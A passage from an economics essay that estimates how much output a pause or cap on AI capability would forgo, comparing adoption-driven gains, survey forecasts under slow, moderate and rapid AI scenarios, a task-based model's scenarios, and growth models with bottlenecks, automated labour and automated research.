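Saving 2.1 percent of work hours would raise output per hour by about 2.1 percent if people used the saved time equally productively. Anthropic's estimates of the potential gain run from about 10 percent to almost 20 percent over a decade. On those figures, American workers have realised between a tenth and a fifth of the gain possible with 2025 models, and most of D is still to come.

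The same data could also mean that the potential was smaller to begin with. If the 2.1 percent comes entirely from the 5.3 percent of hours that people spend using AI, the same work would have taken 7.4 percent of hours without it. AI would then have cut the time needed by 28 percent, far less than the 80 percent that Anthropic's model estimated from chat transcripts. Both figures rest on guesses, the first by users and the second by the model, but the gap between them is large enough to change D by a factor of several.

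Bick and colleagues have the best evidence that some potential is going unused, because they find large differences in AI use between people who do very similar work. Clerical and administrative workers use AI much less than the usual exposure scores predict. Bick and colleagues suggest that modest technical skills, compliance rules and worries about data privacy may hold them back. Training and better software could remove some of these obstacles during a pause, but liability for care or safety work may be harder to overcome. The people who already use AI may also be the ones who gain most from it, in which case each new user would add less than current users do. To find out, researchers would have to give AI to non-users and measure their output, because a survey of who uses AI can't settle the question.

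National statistics show little of that value so far. U.S. nonfarm business output per hour grew 2.1 percent over the year to the third quarter of 2026 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*). That is no faster than the average for the current business cycle, which the bureau estimated in March at 2.2 percent a year. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) judge AI's effect on aggregate productivity to be small so far and think the recent pickup probably has causes older than generative AI.

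*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Nine in ten reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity over the past three years, although 69 percent of the firms used it. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three years, or just under half a point a year. That forecast is an imperfect estimate of D because they may well have been counting on better models.

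The clearest sign of a gain is in the information sector, which includes software and publishing and has the highest adoption in Ramp's data. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) finds that output per hour there has grown much faster than usual since generative AI appeared, and much faster than in the overall economy. Verschuere and Cameron compare productivity in the sectors most exposed to AI with its trend before 2022 and find $642 billion of extra output, about 2 percent of GDP. Most of that is hard to attribute to AI with confidence, because the trend period includes the pandemic and fewer than one firm in twenty reported using AI in production in September 2023.

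### What keeps improving after frontier training stops

Lower prices are the easiest improvement to measure. *Measuring the AI Economy*, a Bank of Canada staff paper that Korinek and McKelvey published in June 2026, estimates how fast a fixed level of AI performance gets cheaper. They sort the models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI services, into tiers by benchmark performance and take the price of the cheapest model in each tier. They then link the monthly price changes into an index, adding a new top tier only in the month after it appears so that its arrival doesn't distort the result.

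The price per token falls by about 97 percent a year, so a dollar buys 35 times as many tokens each year as it did the year before. Answers have also been getting longer, by a factor of about 2.2 a year. After adjusting for this, Korinek and McKelvey estimate that the price per answer falls by 94 percent a year, or a factor of 16.

A pause would probably not preserve all of that. Part of the fall comes from training newer, smaller models that match older, larger ones. Better chips contribute a much smaller part. In the paper's figures for the United States, spending on AI computing grew about 2.4-fold a year and the amount of computing about 3.1-fold, so each dollar bought nearly 1.3 times as much computing as the year before. That is a price fall of about 22 percent a year, the same rate that Aghion and Bunel assumed. Dividing the factor of 16 by 1.3 leaves roughly 12 for smaller models,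 better algorithms and more efficient ways of running them. If a pause banned new models of every size, the yearly fall would be between 22 and 94 percent. If it allowed small training runs, the yearly fall could stay near the top of that range for some time.

How much the rate of price decline matters depends on the task. A task might cost $50 by hand, or $25 with AI, of which $10 is computing and $15 is human review. After two years, the computing costs about $6 if prices fall by 22 percent a year, and about 4 cents if they fall by 94 percent. The saving rises from $25 to $29 in the first case and to $35 in the second. Once computing is nearly free, further price falls save almost nothing because the cost of review remains. The faster price fall matters much more for work that needs a model to run for days, where the computing bill can determine whether anyone uses AI at all.

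Cheap computing can also make results more reliable. A firm can have a model attempt a job ten times, test the results and pass on only the best, which also leaves less to review. So people can still get somewhat more out of existing models under a policy that freezes them.

There are two cautions about the 94 percent figure. It tracks performance on benchmarks, and Korinek and McKelvey are themselves unsure how closely that follows economic value. They also note that the price of computing has been rising, which could slow the decline. (Korinek also works at the Anthropic Institute, though he wrote the paper in his academic role.)

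The other improvements have no comparable index. Engineers can build better harnesses, for instance by connecting a model to a company's records and keeping an audit trail that satisfies its compliance staff. Firms can fine-tune a model on their own past work, within whatever compute limit the policy sets. They can also reorganise how work is done. A claims department might stop asking staff to paste documents into a chat window and have the model prepare every file, with people deciding only the disputed ones. Most adopters use AI in only a few functions, so they still have many such improvements to make.

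A pause might even speed some of it up. Peter McCluskey, who writes the Bayesian Investor blog, thinks it probably makes sense for robot makers to wait a year or two before choosing designs for mass production, because the AI of 2028 is likely to learn new jobs faster. A pause would give them less reason to wait. The same goes for any firm that has put off rebuilding its systems around a model that might soon be obsolete. In that case, D′ would rise above D, at least for a while.

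### A forecast built on adoption

Verschuere and Cameron model how far AI can reach into each job and how fast it gets there, whereas most forecasts of AI's effect concentrate on what the technology can do. They expect AI to add about $1.5 trillion to US output within five years (roughly 5 percent of GDP) and $2 trillion in the longer term (roughly 6 percent).

They start by estimating "workflow completeness", the share of a job's tasks that AI can finish from end to end. They then apply Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how much you can speed up a process when part of it stays slow:

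speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the work that AI takes over, and s is how many times faster it does that share. However large s is, the overall speed-up can't exceed 1/(1 − p). The estimated ceilings on p are 12 percent for construction, 68 percent for information, technology and finance, and 75 percent for customer service. Construction work could therefore go at most 1.14 times as fast, and customer service at most 4 times as fast.

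Four rates determine how quickly each sector approaches its ceiling: how fast AI becomes able to do a task, how fast firms give workers the tools, how fast they redesign work around them, and how fast AI replaces people. The redesign drives productivity in this model, and the authors think it lags well behind the spread of the tools.

The five-year date is therefore ambitious. On the earlier curve with a 100 percent ceiling, the share of firms using AI closes about 74 percent of its remaining gap to the ceiling in five years, and $1.5 trillion is 75 percent of $2 trillion. So the productivity gains would have to arrive about as fast as firms adopt the tools. In the model, AI also eliminates around 20 million jobs, and its authors accept that income and demand would suffer if those workers didn't find new ones.

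Verschuere and Cameron assume that the ceilings do not rise as models improve, because physical work, regulation and personal relationships set them. This assumption matters more than any other for estimating the cost of a pause. If it is right, all of the $2 trillion belongs in D, a permanent cap would cost almost nothing in the long run, and a pause would cost something only where today's models still fall short of the ceilings. But an AI system that could control a capable robot would presumably do more than 12 percent of construction work, and the fixed ceiling excludes that possibility. The $2 trillion is therefore more useful as an estimate of D than as evidence that N is small. Verschuere and Cameron work for Liminal Capital, a trading firm whose own account may hold positions in AI companies, and they disclose that they could gain if such assets rise.

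### What it costs to adopt late

Slow adoption and a cap on capability cause separate losses, and it is easy to misapply an estimate of one to the other. If every firm adopts AI a year late, the economy follows the same S-curve one year behind and eventually reaches the same level. Before discounting, the total loss equals the full yearly gain times the length of the delay. For a gain of $2 trillion a year, a one-year delay costs $2 trillion, spread over the years of diffusion. With r at 0.5, the loss peaks at about $250 billion in a single year, then shrinks towards zero.

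A cap that leaves existing systems alone removes only gains beyond that $2 trillion. A study that compares early and late adopters of the same technology estimates D − D′, so its result bears on a pause only if the pause slows diffusion. If the study makes that comparison near the middle of the curve, a delay looks like a large and permanent loss of output, although most of the loss later disappears. It also matters who paid for the study, since a company that sells AI benefits when its customers worry about being late.

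### Would growth stop or speed up?

The two opposing views of D and N quoted at the start came from Matthew Barnett and McCluskey. Barnett's view is that a halt would end nearly all growth, and he compares it to pausing electricity in 1880, which would have held back most other technologies. McCluskey's is that growth would still pass 5 percent a year. Neither gives a full model, but you can work out roughly what each has to assume.

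Barnett relies on simple growth models in which AI that can substitute for human labour raises growth tenfold or more. If growth would otherwise have risen from 2 to 20 percent a year, a halt would forfeit 18 of the 20 points, and "nearly all growth" would be a fair description. But that economy doesn't exist yet. Output per hour is now growing at about 2 percent a year, with little visible help from AI. A two-year pause would lower growth by anything like 18 points a year only if, without it, AI that can replace most workers would have arrived and spread within those two years. The electricity comparison also favours his argument, because pausing electricity sounds like turning it off, while most pause proposals would leave existing AI running.

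McCluskey's number requires a large contribution from D. If everything other than AI adds 2 percentage points of growth, AI has to add at least 3. At that pace, the $2 trillion forecast by Verschuere and Cameron would be used up in about two years, and even Anthropic's highest figure, almost 20 percent, would last only six years. Office work alone therefore can't keep growth above 5 percent for long.

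McCluskey therefore brings in robots. He thinks current AI is intelligent enough to replace a fair amount of manual labour, and that the remaining work is fairly ordinary engineering: choosing which robots to mass-produce, training them for particular jobs and perhaps making chips more energy-efficient. Even with a pause by 2027, he expects robots to replace at least 10 percent of manual labour by 2030. If, for illustration, manual work earns 30 percent of wages and wages are 60 percent of output, a tenth of manual labour costs 1.8 percent of output. Robots that did that work at half the price would raise output by 0.9 percent, or about 0.3 points a year over three years. His forecast for 2030 would therefore not bring growth to 5 percent by then. To reach that rate later, robots would have to keep multiplying quickly through the 2030s while the intelligence that runs them stayed roughly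 the same.

Barnett is confident that robots will not replace 10 percent of current manual labour by 2030, with or without a pause, though he might accept a weaker version of the claim.

McCluskey and Barnett disagree less than they appear to, because McCluskey is describing how well the economy would do under a halt and Barnett how much better it would have done without one. McCluskey also regards growth above 10 percent a year as close to inevitable if AI keeps improving. If a halt held growth to a little over 5 percent, the economy would lose about half its growth, a larger loss than would be possible under most economists' forecasts.

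They also have different policies in mind. McCluskey assumes that robotics would continue, but Barnett points out that many pause proposals limit the supply of AI chips, which robot makers need for training and for generating practice data in simulation. He accepts that robotics would suffer less than language models, because it is held back more by a lack of data than by a lack of computing power. McCluskey's growth rate for a pause therefore depends on the policy letting robot makers keep buying chips.

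## Comparing forecasts for slower and faster AI progress

Barnett and McCluskey each described the economy under one level of AI. To estimate N more systematically, you can take forecasts of the same economy at several levels of AI capability and read the gap between them as the value of the extra capability:

N ≈ output with more capable AI − output with less capable AI

This gap equals the cost of a cap only if the lower forecast describes AI at about the level the cap would allow and the higher one describes what would have happened without the cap. The two economies should also differ only in AI capability and its effects. If firms in the faster scenario also adopt AI more eagerly for reasons other than capability, part of the gap belongs in D.

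### Growth forecasts under three scenarios

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked people to forecast the US economy under three scenarios for AI. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute and the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago led the study, which ran from October 2025 to February 2026. The final sample had 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy research, 401 members of the public and 38 superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate forecasts. The scenarios describe what AI can do by the end of 2030:

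- Slow: AI is a capable assistant. It can write a literature review as well as a good PhD student and handle half of the freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person a day. Robots can unload the dishwasher in some homes.
- Moderate: AI is an effective collaborator. It can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days, and automated laboratories make rapid advances in solar cells. Robotaxis can drive anywhere a person can.
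- Rapid: AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It outperforms all freelance programmers, paralegals and customer service agents, and shortens years of research to months or days. Robots can help in any home or factory.

A capability counts only if AI can do the work as cheaply and reliably as people do today. The researchers told respondents that the scenarios describe what AI can do, and that regulation, social norms or integration problems could delay its use.

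Respondents forecast average GDP growth for 2025–2029 and for 2045–2049, once under each scenario and once with no scenario assumed (the unconditional forecast). The table gives the median answers, in percent a year.

| Group and period | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Unconditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists, 2025–2029 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 3.3 | 2.5 |
| AI experts, 2025–2029 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 3.7 | 2.5 |
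| Superforecasters, 2025–2029 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 3.7 | 2.5 |
| Public, 2025–2029 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 3.5 | 2.4 |
| Economists, 2045–2049 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| AI experts, 2045–2049 | 2.6 | 4.0 | 5.3 | 3.0 |
| Superforecasters, 2045–2049 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| Public, 2045–2049 | 2.2 | 3.0 | 4.5 | 3.0 |

Karger and colleagues compare the economists' forecast for the rapid scenario with their unconditional forecast. In the rapid scenario, growth is 3.5 percent a year by mid-century and GDP is $54.7 trillion in 2050, compared with 2.5 percent and $43.7 trillion in the unconditional forecast. The unconditional forecast already allows for a good deal of AI progress, since the economists on average gave the moderate scenario a 47 percent chance and the rapid one 14 percent. The $11 trillion difference therefore does not measure the cost of a cap that prevents rapid progress.

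The slow scenario is the better comparison. At 2.0 percent growth a year, GDP would reach about $39 trillion in 2050, 29 percent less than in the rapid scenario. The same calculation gives a gap of 33 percent for the superforecasters, 37 percent for the public and 39 percent for the AI experts. The dollar figures imply GDP of about $24 trillion in 2025, well below its actual value, so they are evidently in the prices of an earlier year. The percentages are therefore safer to reuse.

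Nobody knows which scenario a cap would prevent, so the expected loss is an average over all three. With the economists' probabilities, expected GDP in 2050 is about $44 trillion, and a policy that guaranteed the slow scenario would reduce it by about 13 percent. That average uses median growth forecasts, which leave out the most extreme outcomes. A quarter of the AI experts put growth in the rapid scenario at 10 percent a year or more by the late 2040s. If they are right, the loss would be several times larger.

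By 2030 the gap is much smaller. Five years of 2.0 percent growth instead of 3.3 percent leaves GDP 6 percent lower. The forecast period also ends a year before the date the scenarios describe, so it covers only the years before AI would reach those capabilities.

The economists' gap may be too small. The survey prominently displayed historical growth rates, and Karger and colleagues suggest that respondents may have stayed too close to them. Some economists also lowered their growth forecasts for the rapid scenario to account for the chance of social unrest or loss of control over AI. The economists' 3.5 percent forecast therefore already subtracts some harm, so weighing a cap's safety benefits against the lost growth would count part of those benefits twice. Only about 3 percent of the invited experts completed the survey, and the economists who did were younger and more often European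 than those invited. The researchers reweighted the economists' answers to correct for these differences, with little effect on the results.

The gap in labour productivity growth between the scenarios is a poor estimate of the gap in GDP growth. For the late 2040s, economists expect output per hour to grow 2 percentage points a year faster in the rapid scenario than in the slow one, but GDP to grow only 1.5 points faster, because they expect fewer people to be working in the rapid scenario.

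### How close the slow scenario comes to a cap

A cap taking effect in December 2026 would hold AI above the slow scenario, at least for work done on a computer. Leading models often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI has proved famous open conjectures in mathematics, which is much harder than reviewing literature. Robotics is harder to judge, because a robot that unloads dishwashers counts only if it does so as cheaply and reliably as a person. Overall, AI in late 2026 is probably between the slow and moderate scenarios, though some of its research abilities exceed both.

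Forecasters had already begun to expect faster progress. In February 2026 a separate group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, answered a shorter version of the survey. Its 54 economists gave the slow scenario a median probability of 25 percent, compared with about 40 percent in the main survey, and the rapid scenario 20 percent, compared with 10 percent. They also expected somewhat more growth if progress was slow. Their forecasts put GDP in 2050 about 23 percent lower in the slow scenario than in the rapid one, compared with 29 percent in the main survey.

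If the slow scenario is already out of date, only the moderate and rapid scenarios remain possible without a policy. The economists' probabilities for those two give an expected GDP of about $48 trillion in 2050. A cap at the slow level would cost about 19 percent of that, and a cap at the moderate level about 4 percent. A cap at today's level should cost somewhere in between. The range is wide because the moderate scenario plausibly describes the cap and is also the most likely outcome without one.

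All these figures also understate the cost of a permanent cap. The scenarios specify what AI can do in 2030 but not afterward. Someone forecasting growth in 2048 after slow progress to 2030 can reasonably assume that AI kept improving in the 2030s and 2040s. The 2050 gap is therefore closer to the cost of slow progress to 2030 than to the cost of a permanent cap.

Economists also expect people to use AI more if progress is rapid. They forecast that AI will assist with 8 percent of work hours in 2030 after slow progress and 24 percent after rapid progress, rising to 25 and 62 percent in 2050. If people use AI more because it has become better, the extra use belongs in N, and the respondents were told to treat adoption as separate from capability. But they may also have pictured a rapid world as one with looser rules or more investment. In discussing their labour force forecasts, Karger and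 colleagues warn that worlds with rapid and slow progress probably differ in more than AI capability, so the gap between the forecasts does not measure the effect of capability alone.

### The forecast effect of a compute tax

The survey also covered a tax that would make computing for AI more expensive. The tax would be $50 per megawatt-hour on the electricity of heavy AI users above a set threshold, and the revenue would go back to consumers. The economists' median forecast was a change of zero percentage points in annual GDP growth to 2030, with or without rapid AI progress.

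This is a poor guide to the cost of a cap because the tax is so small. If an advanced chip draws a kilowatt around the clock, including its share of the cooling, it uses about 8.8 megawatt-hours a year. The tax on that is at most $440 a year, while the chip itself costs about $31,000 at the price Scher and colleagues use. The tax would hardly change a developer's plans, but a ban on large training runs would stop them.

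The economists' forecast for a policy that would speed up AI progress is more useful. They expected a federal programme spending 0.4 percent of GDP a year on AI research and infrastructure to add 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points to annual growth by 2030. They therefore expected a few years of faster progress to raise growth, but by much less than the 1.3-point difference between the slow and rapid scenarios.

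### A model with three settings

A model with separate inputs for AI capability and adoption can show how much of a gap comes from each, which a survey can't do. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) presents such a model, built for the Anthropic Institute, which belongs to Anthropic. The model compares the US economy with and without AI up to the start of 2030.

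The model divides all work into tasks and each task into single instances, such as one contract review. The scenarios depend on five assumptions about those tasks, and the table converts them from the paper's units. For example, the paper gives the productivity gain as a logarithm, so 0.45 becomes 57 percent in the table.

| Assumption for 2030 | Mid-2026 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
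| *m*: share of the economy's tasks that AI affects | 14% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| *d*: share of that work actually done with AI | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| *a*: productivity gain where AI is used | 35–57% | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| *ψ*: share of AI work done without a person | – | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| *ρ*: new human tasks per 100 automated | – | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| **Result:** GDP above the no-AI path | – | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32.4% |
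| **Result:** GDP growth in the year to 2030 | – | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |

Productivity follows the same logic as Acemoglu's formula. In the substantial scenario, TFP rises by roughly 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or about 3 percent, where 0.6 is the labour share. GDP rises by much more than that because of automation. When a machine takes over a task, the person who did it can move to other work, and the economy needs more machines. To a first approximation,

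GDP gain ≈ *mda* + (1 − *ρ*)*ψmd* − losses from bottlenecks and dearer capital

In the substantial scenario, the first term, the saving on each task, is 5.4 percent. The second term, the work that moves from people to capital minus the new tasks that people take on, is 6.75 percent. Bottlenecks subtract about 2 points because Korinek and colleagues set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at a low 0.5. Rising demand for capital makes it more expensive, which subtracts another 1.5 points. The total is about 8.6 percent. The full simulation, which includes unemployment among displaced workers, gives 8.3 percent.

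The gains from AI depend partly on investment in extra machines. The capital stock is 14 percent larger than without AI in the substantial scenario and 56 percent larger in the extreme one. Lost GDP therefore overstates what people would lose under a cap, since they would also save the cost of that investment. The gain in the substantial scenario falls to 6.4 percent if investors are slower to supply capital and rises to 10 percent if they supply any amount at the same return.

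### From scenarios to the cost of a cap

Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, an interactive version of the model, puts GDP in 2030 at $34.1 trillion in the modest scenario, $36.3 trillion in the substantial one and $44.4 trillion in the extreme one, all in 2025 prices. A cap that moved the economy from the substantial scenario to the modest one would therefore lower GDP in 2030 by $2.2 trillion, or 6 percent. If the cap moved it from the extreme scenario to the modest one, GDP would be $10.3 trillion, or 23 percent, lower.

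The 6 percent loss equals the economists' gap between slow and rapid progress by 2030, but the two figures are for very different levels of AI. GDP in the substantial scenario grows by about 3.4 percent a year on average from 2024, almost exactly what the economists expect in their rapid scenario. The AI in the rapid scenario is much closer to that in the extreme scenario, where growth averages nearly 7 percent. When the studies are compared by capability, the loss from preventing much the same technology is 6 percent in the economists' forecasts and 23 percent in the other study, because the forecasters disagree about how the technology would affect the economy.

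Both of the model's loss estimates also combine several changes. In the substantial scenario, AI affects 50 percent more tasks than in the modest one and raises productivity more on each. Firms also use AI on twice as large a share of those tasks, more of that use is automation, and fewer new jobs appear for people. A cap would directly limit only the number of tasks affected and the productivity gain on each. The modest scenario also doesn't represent a freeze well, because the share of tasks that AI affects still grows from 14 to 20 percent.

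### Holding capability fixed

The next table gives closer estimates, which are calculated from the paper's equations but do not appear in the paper. The calculations hold some inputs at their mid-2026 values and let the others follow the substantial scenario. They use the paper's exact solution for an economy in which displaced workers find new jobs at once, which gives 8.9 percent for the full scenario instead of the published 8.3 percent. The mid-2026 productivity gain in this scenario is 0.35 in logs, or 42 percent.

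| What the cap holds at mid-2026 values | GDP in 2030 above the no-AI path | Loss from the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.9% | – |
| Productivity gain per task | 8.2% | 0.7% |
| Productivity gain and range of tasks | 3.7% | 4.8% |
| Both, with automation and new tasks as in the modest scenario | 2.4% | 5.9% |

The third row is the closest to a literal cap. The share of tasks that AI affects permanently stays at 14 percent, while firms quadruple their use of AI on those tasks. About two fifths of the GDP gain remains.

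Whether that row is right depends on what the 14 percent measures. Korinek and colleagues took it from data on the tasks for which people were using Claude at work in late 2025, with assistive use counted at half. It is closer to a record of where people have adopted AI than to a limit on what AI can do, and the researchers call it conservative. Their 2030 figures come instead from a 2024 study in which people rated whether a language model, sometimes with extra software, could speed up various tasks. The raters had GPT-4 in mind, and the 30 percent in the substantial scenario is in the middle of their ratings. On that basis, existing AI could reach 30 percent of tasks with no new capability, and the loss from a cap would be close to the 0.7 percent in the second row.

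If AI were capped at its late-2026 level, the loss by 2030 would probably fall between those two rows. AI can already do some of the tasks that people don't yet use it for. Others need more reliability than current models have, even if they were rated highly in 2024.

The last row allows for automation also depending on capability, since companies might keep more people involved in the work if models stopped improving. But Korinek and colleagues cite evidence that about three quarters of use through Anthropic's API already looks like automation, the same share as in the substantial scenario. A freeze would therefore not necessarily reduce automation.

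The calculation also assumes that use reaches 40 percent with or without a freeze, although a freeze could speed adoption up or slow it down.

The same calculation gives a far larger loss for the extreme scenario. With the range of tasks and the productivity gain held at their mid-2026 values, GDP is 8.3 percent above the no-AI path. The same formula gives 43 percent for the full scenario, so the loss is 24 percent. The published gain is only 32 percent because nearly 12 percent of workers are unemployed in that scenario, and the loss relative to that figure is about 18 percent. Even this estimate rests on assumptions favorable to the cap, namely that firms would use frozen models on 60 percent of the affected work and run nine tenths of that without a person. Anthropic thinks the extreme scenario would probably require AI that improves itself, which a cap would presumably forbid.

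Calculating an expected cost also requires a probability for each scenario, which Korinek and colleagues don't give. Their survey of 10,980 American adults in August 2026 is a partial substitute. When they put each person's answers into the model, the median result for GDP in 2030 was 8.6 percent above the no-AI path, close to the substantial scenario, and the middle half of the results ran from 3 to 19 percent. The typical respondent's assumptions differed from that scenario's, with AI able to affect 44 percent of the economy's tasks but automating only about half of the work it does. Putting the median answers into the full-employment formula and then freezing the range of tasks and the gain per task at mid-2026 values gives a loss of about 7 percent, compared with 4.8 percent in the substantial scenario. Forecasts with the same GDP can therefore imply different costs for a cap, depending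 on how much of the growth comes from better AI.

These calculations stop at 2030, and the scenarios diverge almost entirely after 2027. The model also leaves out robots and gives AI very little effect on research. Even in the extreme scenario, the economy's stock of ideas is only 0.6 percent larger in 2030 than it would have been without AI. At least two economists who reviewed a draft thought it might underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress. If those reviewers are right, much of the cost of a lasting cap would come from lost discoveries that the model doesn't include.

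## Choosing a growth model for AI beyond today's frontier

A cap could last for decades beyond 2030, so estimating its cost requires a model of how an economy grows once AI can do most kinds of work. Existing models produce very different results. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) collects forecasts in which AI adds from 0.1 to 30 percentage points to annual growth over the next decade. For the United States, the article puts the gap between the extremes at nearly a quadrillion dollars by 2035. That figure makes sense only as a ten-year total, since the gap in 2035 alone would be about $300 trillion.

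The same article describes a 25-fold difference between Acemoglu's result and one of Korinek's, but this compares a total gain of 0.71 percent over ten years with growth of 18 percent in a single year. The yearly rates differ by a factor of more than 200. The 18 and 30 percent figures also include growth from sources other than AI, so AI's own contribution is a couple of percentage points smaller.

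*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists 14 forecasts published since March 2023. Twelve are between 0.07 and 2.8 percentage points a year, and the other two are 18 and 30. Both high forecasts are for AI that can eventually do all work. Most of the others estimate the gains from using tools like those of 2023 to 2025 on the tasks they can help with.

The amount of growth AI is assumed to add affects the estimated cost of a cap far more than any other input. Suppose the economy would grow by 2 percent a year without AI, and a cap prevents all the growth AI would have added. After ten years, output is 1 percent lower if AI would have added 0.1 percentage points a year, and 14 percent lower if it would have added the 1.5 points that Goldman Sachs forecast in 2023. The loss is 77 percent if total growth with AI would have been 18 percent a year, and 91 percent if it would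 have been 30 percent.

### How bottlenecks limit the gain

Economists usually model output as a combination of tasks that all have to get done. If yᵢ is the amount produced of task *i* and σ is the elasticity of substitution,

Y = (average of yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

With σ at 0.5, both exponents are −1 and the formula becomes

Y = 1 / (average of 1/yᵢ)

If the economy starts with one unit of every task, Y is 1. If AI then makes the supply of a share *s* of the tasks unlimited, 1/yᵢ falls to zero for those tasks. If everyone else stays in their present work, there is still one unit of each remaining task. The average of 1/yᵢ is then 1 − s, so output rises to 1/(1 − s).

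If the people whose tasks AI took over move to the remaining tasks, each of those tasks gets 1/(1 − s) times as many workers and produces 1/(1 − s) times as much. The average falls to (1 − s)², and output rises to 1/(1 − s)².

Suppose a cap holds *s* at 10 percent when it would otherwise have reached 30 percent. If displaced workers do not move, output is 1.11 with the cap and 1.43 without it, a loss of 22 percent. If they do move, output is 1.23 with the cap and 2.04 without it, a loss of about 40 percent. The estimate therefore depends heavily on what displaced workers do, which has more to do with labour markets than with AI.

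For other elasticities σ, the exponent on 1/(1 − s) is σ/(1 − σ) if workers stay and 1/(1 − σ) if they move. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) uses a σ of 0.3, and Korinek and colleagues use 0.5. The default in *GATE* (2025), a model from the research organisation Epoch AI, implies a σ of about 0.61. The table applies each elasticity to the same cap.

| Elasticity of substitution | Loss if workers stay put | Loss if workers move |
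|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (Jones and Tonetti) | 10% | 30% |
| 0.5 (Korinek and colleagues) | 22% | 40% |
| 0.61 (*GATE*) | 32% | 47% |

Treating the affected tasks as free is a limiting case. If AI made people only ten times as productive at those tasks, the losses in the middle row would be 20 and 27 percent. Much of the gain from moving workers therefore depends on AI needing almost no human help.

Charles Jones, a growth economist at Stanford, calls the scarce tasks "weak links". Software accounts for about 2 percent of US GDP, and in his work with Tonetti, an infinite supply of it would raise GDP by only about 2 percent at an elasticity of 0.5. If AI did half of all paid work, which makes up a third of GDP, with infinite productivity, GDP would rise by 18 percent at an elasticity of 0.3 and 50 percent at 0.5. These results assume that workers don't move to other work. Jones's *A.I. and Our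 Economic Future* (2026) gives the example of computers that invert matrices very quickly while people still have to decide which matrix to invert. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), which summarises his argument, adds that AI won't create more land or natural resources, and that slow organisational and political change can also be a weak link.

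Weak links make a cap cheap over a few years, but the historical half of Jones and Tonetti's paper suggests that a lasting cap would be expensive. Jones and Tonetti calculated that if the set of automated tasks in American private business had frozen in 1950, with machines still improving at the tasks they already did, 87 percent of TFP growth up to 2023 would have been lost. Most growth came from automating more tasks, because the tasks that only people do soon limit the gains from better machines on a fixed set of tasks.

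A capability cap would be a similar freeze, but only on AI. D would approach a ceiling, while the forgone N would keep growing. The 87 percent figure is rough because Jones and Tonetti dated the automation of each task by asking ChatGPT's research tool, a step they call heroic. It also covers every kind of machine, and under a cap on AI, tractors and ordinary software could still automate new tasks.

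### AI as labour that can be accumulated

Nothing so far produces growth of 30 percent a year. The usual argument for growth that fast starts from the fact that computers can be multiplied more quickly than people. With a fixed workforce, doubling the stock of machines and buildings raises output by only about a third. If AI systems can do the work of people, a company can double its workforce as well, and output doubles.

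Tom Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy defines explosive growth as the world economy growing by more than 30 percent a year. It finds a precedent in most of the last 10,000 years, when growth accelerated because extra output fed more people, who produced more output and more ideas. That link broke in the late nineteenth century, when richer families began having fewer children. AI workers would restore it, because extra output could be used to build more of them.

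How fast such an economy grows depends on investment:

growth = share of output invested × output per dollar of capital − depreciation

Jones and Tonetti use a 20 percent investment share, 40 cents of yearly output per dollar of capital and 5 percent depreciation. Those values give growth of only 3 percent a year. To reach 30 percent, the economy could invest 35 percent of its output in capital that produced a dollar a year for every dollar spent. Chips running very capable AI might produce that much, especially as computing gets cheaper, but factories and power stations do not. Replacing workers with AI would therefore lead to explosive growth only if the AI were also cheap or the technology kept improving.

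Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, add that automating many tasks within a short period would itself raise output dramatically. They also go through nine counterarguments, including regulation, production bottlenecks and the difficulty of making AI do what people intend. Karger and colleagues report that Erdil and Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at about 50% if AI that can broadly substitute for human labour exists.

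Bottlenecks can limit growth by this route too. In Jones and Tonetti's model, if people must always do 5 percent of essential tasks, free AI on the other 95 percent raises output by a factor of 3.6 at an elasticity of substitution of 0.3. Growth then slows to the rate at which people improve at the remaining tasks, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5 percent a year. A rule that permanently kept a small set of essential tasks for people could therefore replace explosive growth with a very large one-time rise in output. The economy under the rule would be several times richer than today's. But after explosive growth, an economy without the rule would produce so much more that the rule's yearly cost would be almost all of that output.

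### Automated research and its physical limits

AI could also raise growth by speeding up research. Everyone can use the same idea at once, so a faster flow of ideas raises productivity everywhere. Today that flow depends on the number of researchers, which grows slowly. If AI could do the research, the flow would depend on computing power instead. More ideas would make computing cheaper and more capable, which would produce still more ideas. Aghion, Jones and Jones modeled this feedback loop in earlier work and found that growth can explode if AI fully automates the production of both goods and ideas.

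Research also has weak links. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) reviews this work and cites Benjamin Jones's argument that the hardest research steps to improve limit the gains from using AI on the rest. Suppose a new drug takes ten years, four for design and analysis and six for trials. If AI made design and analysis instantaneous, drugs would arrive 1.67 times as fast, which matches the 1/(1 − s) formula. The more generous formula doesn't apply, because extra staff can't shorten a trial that has to follow patients for years.

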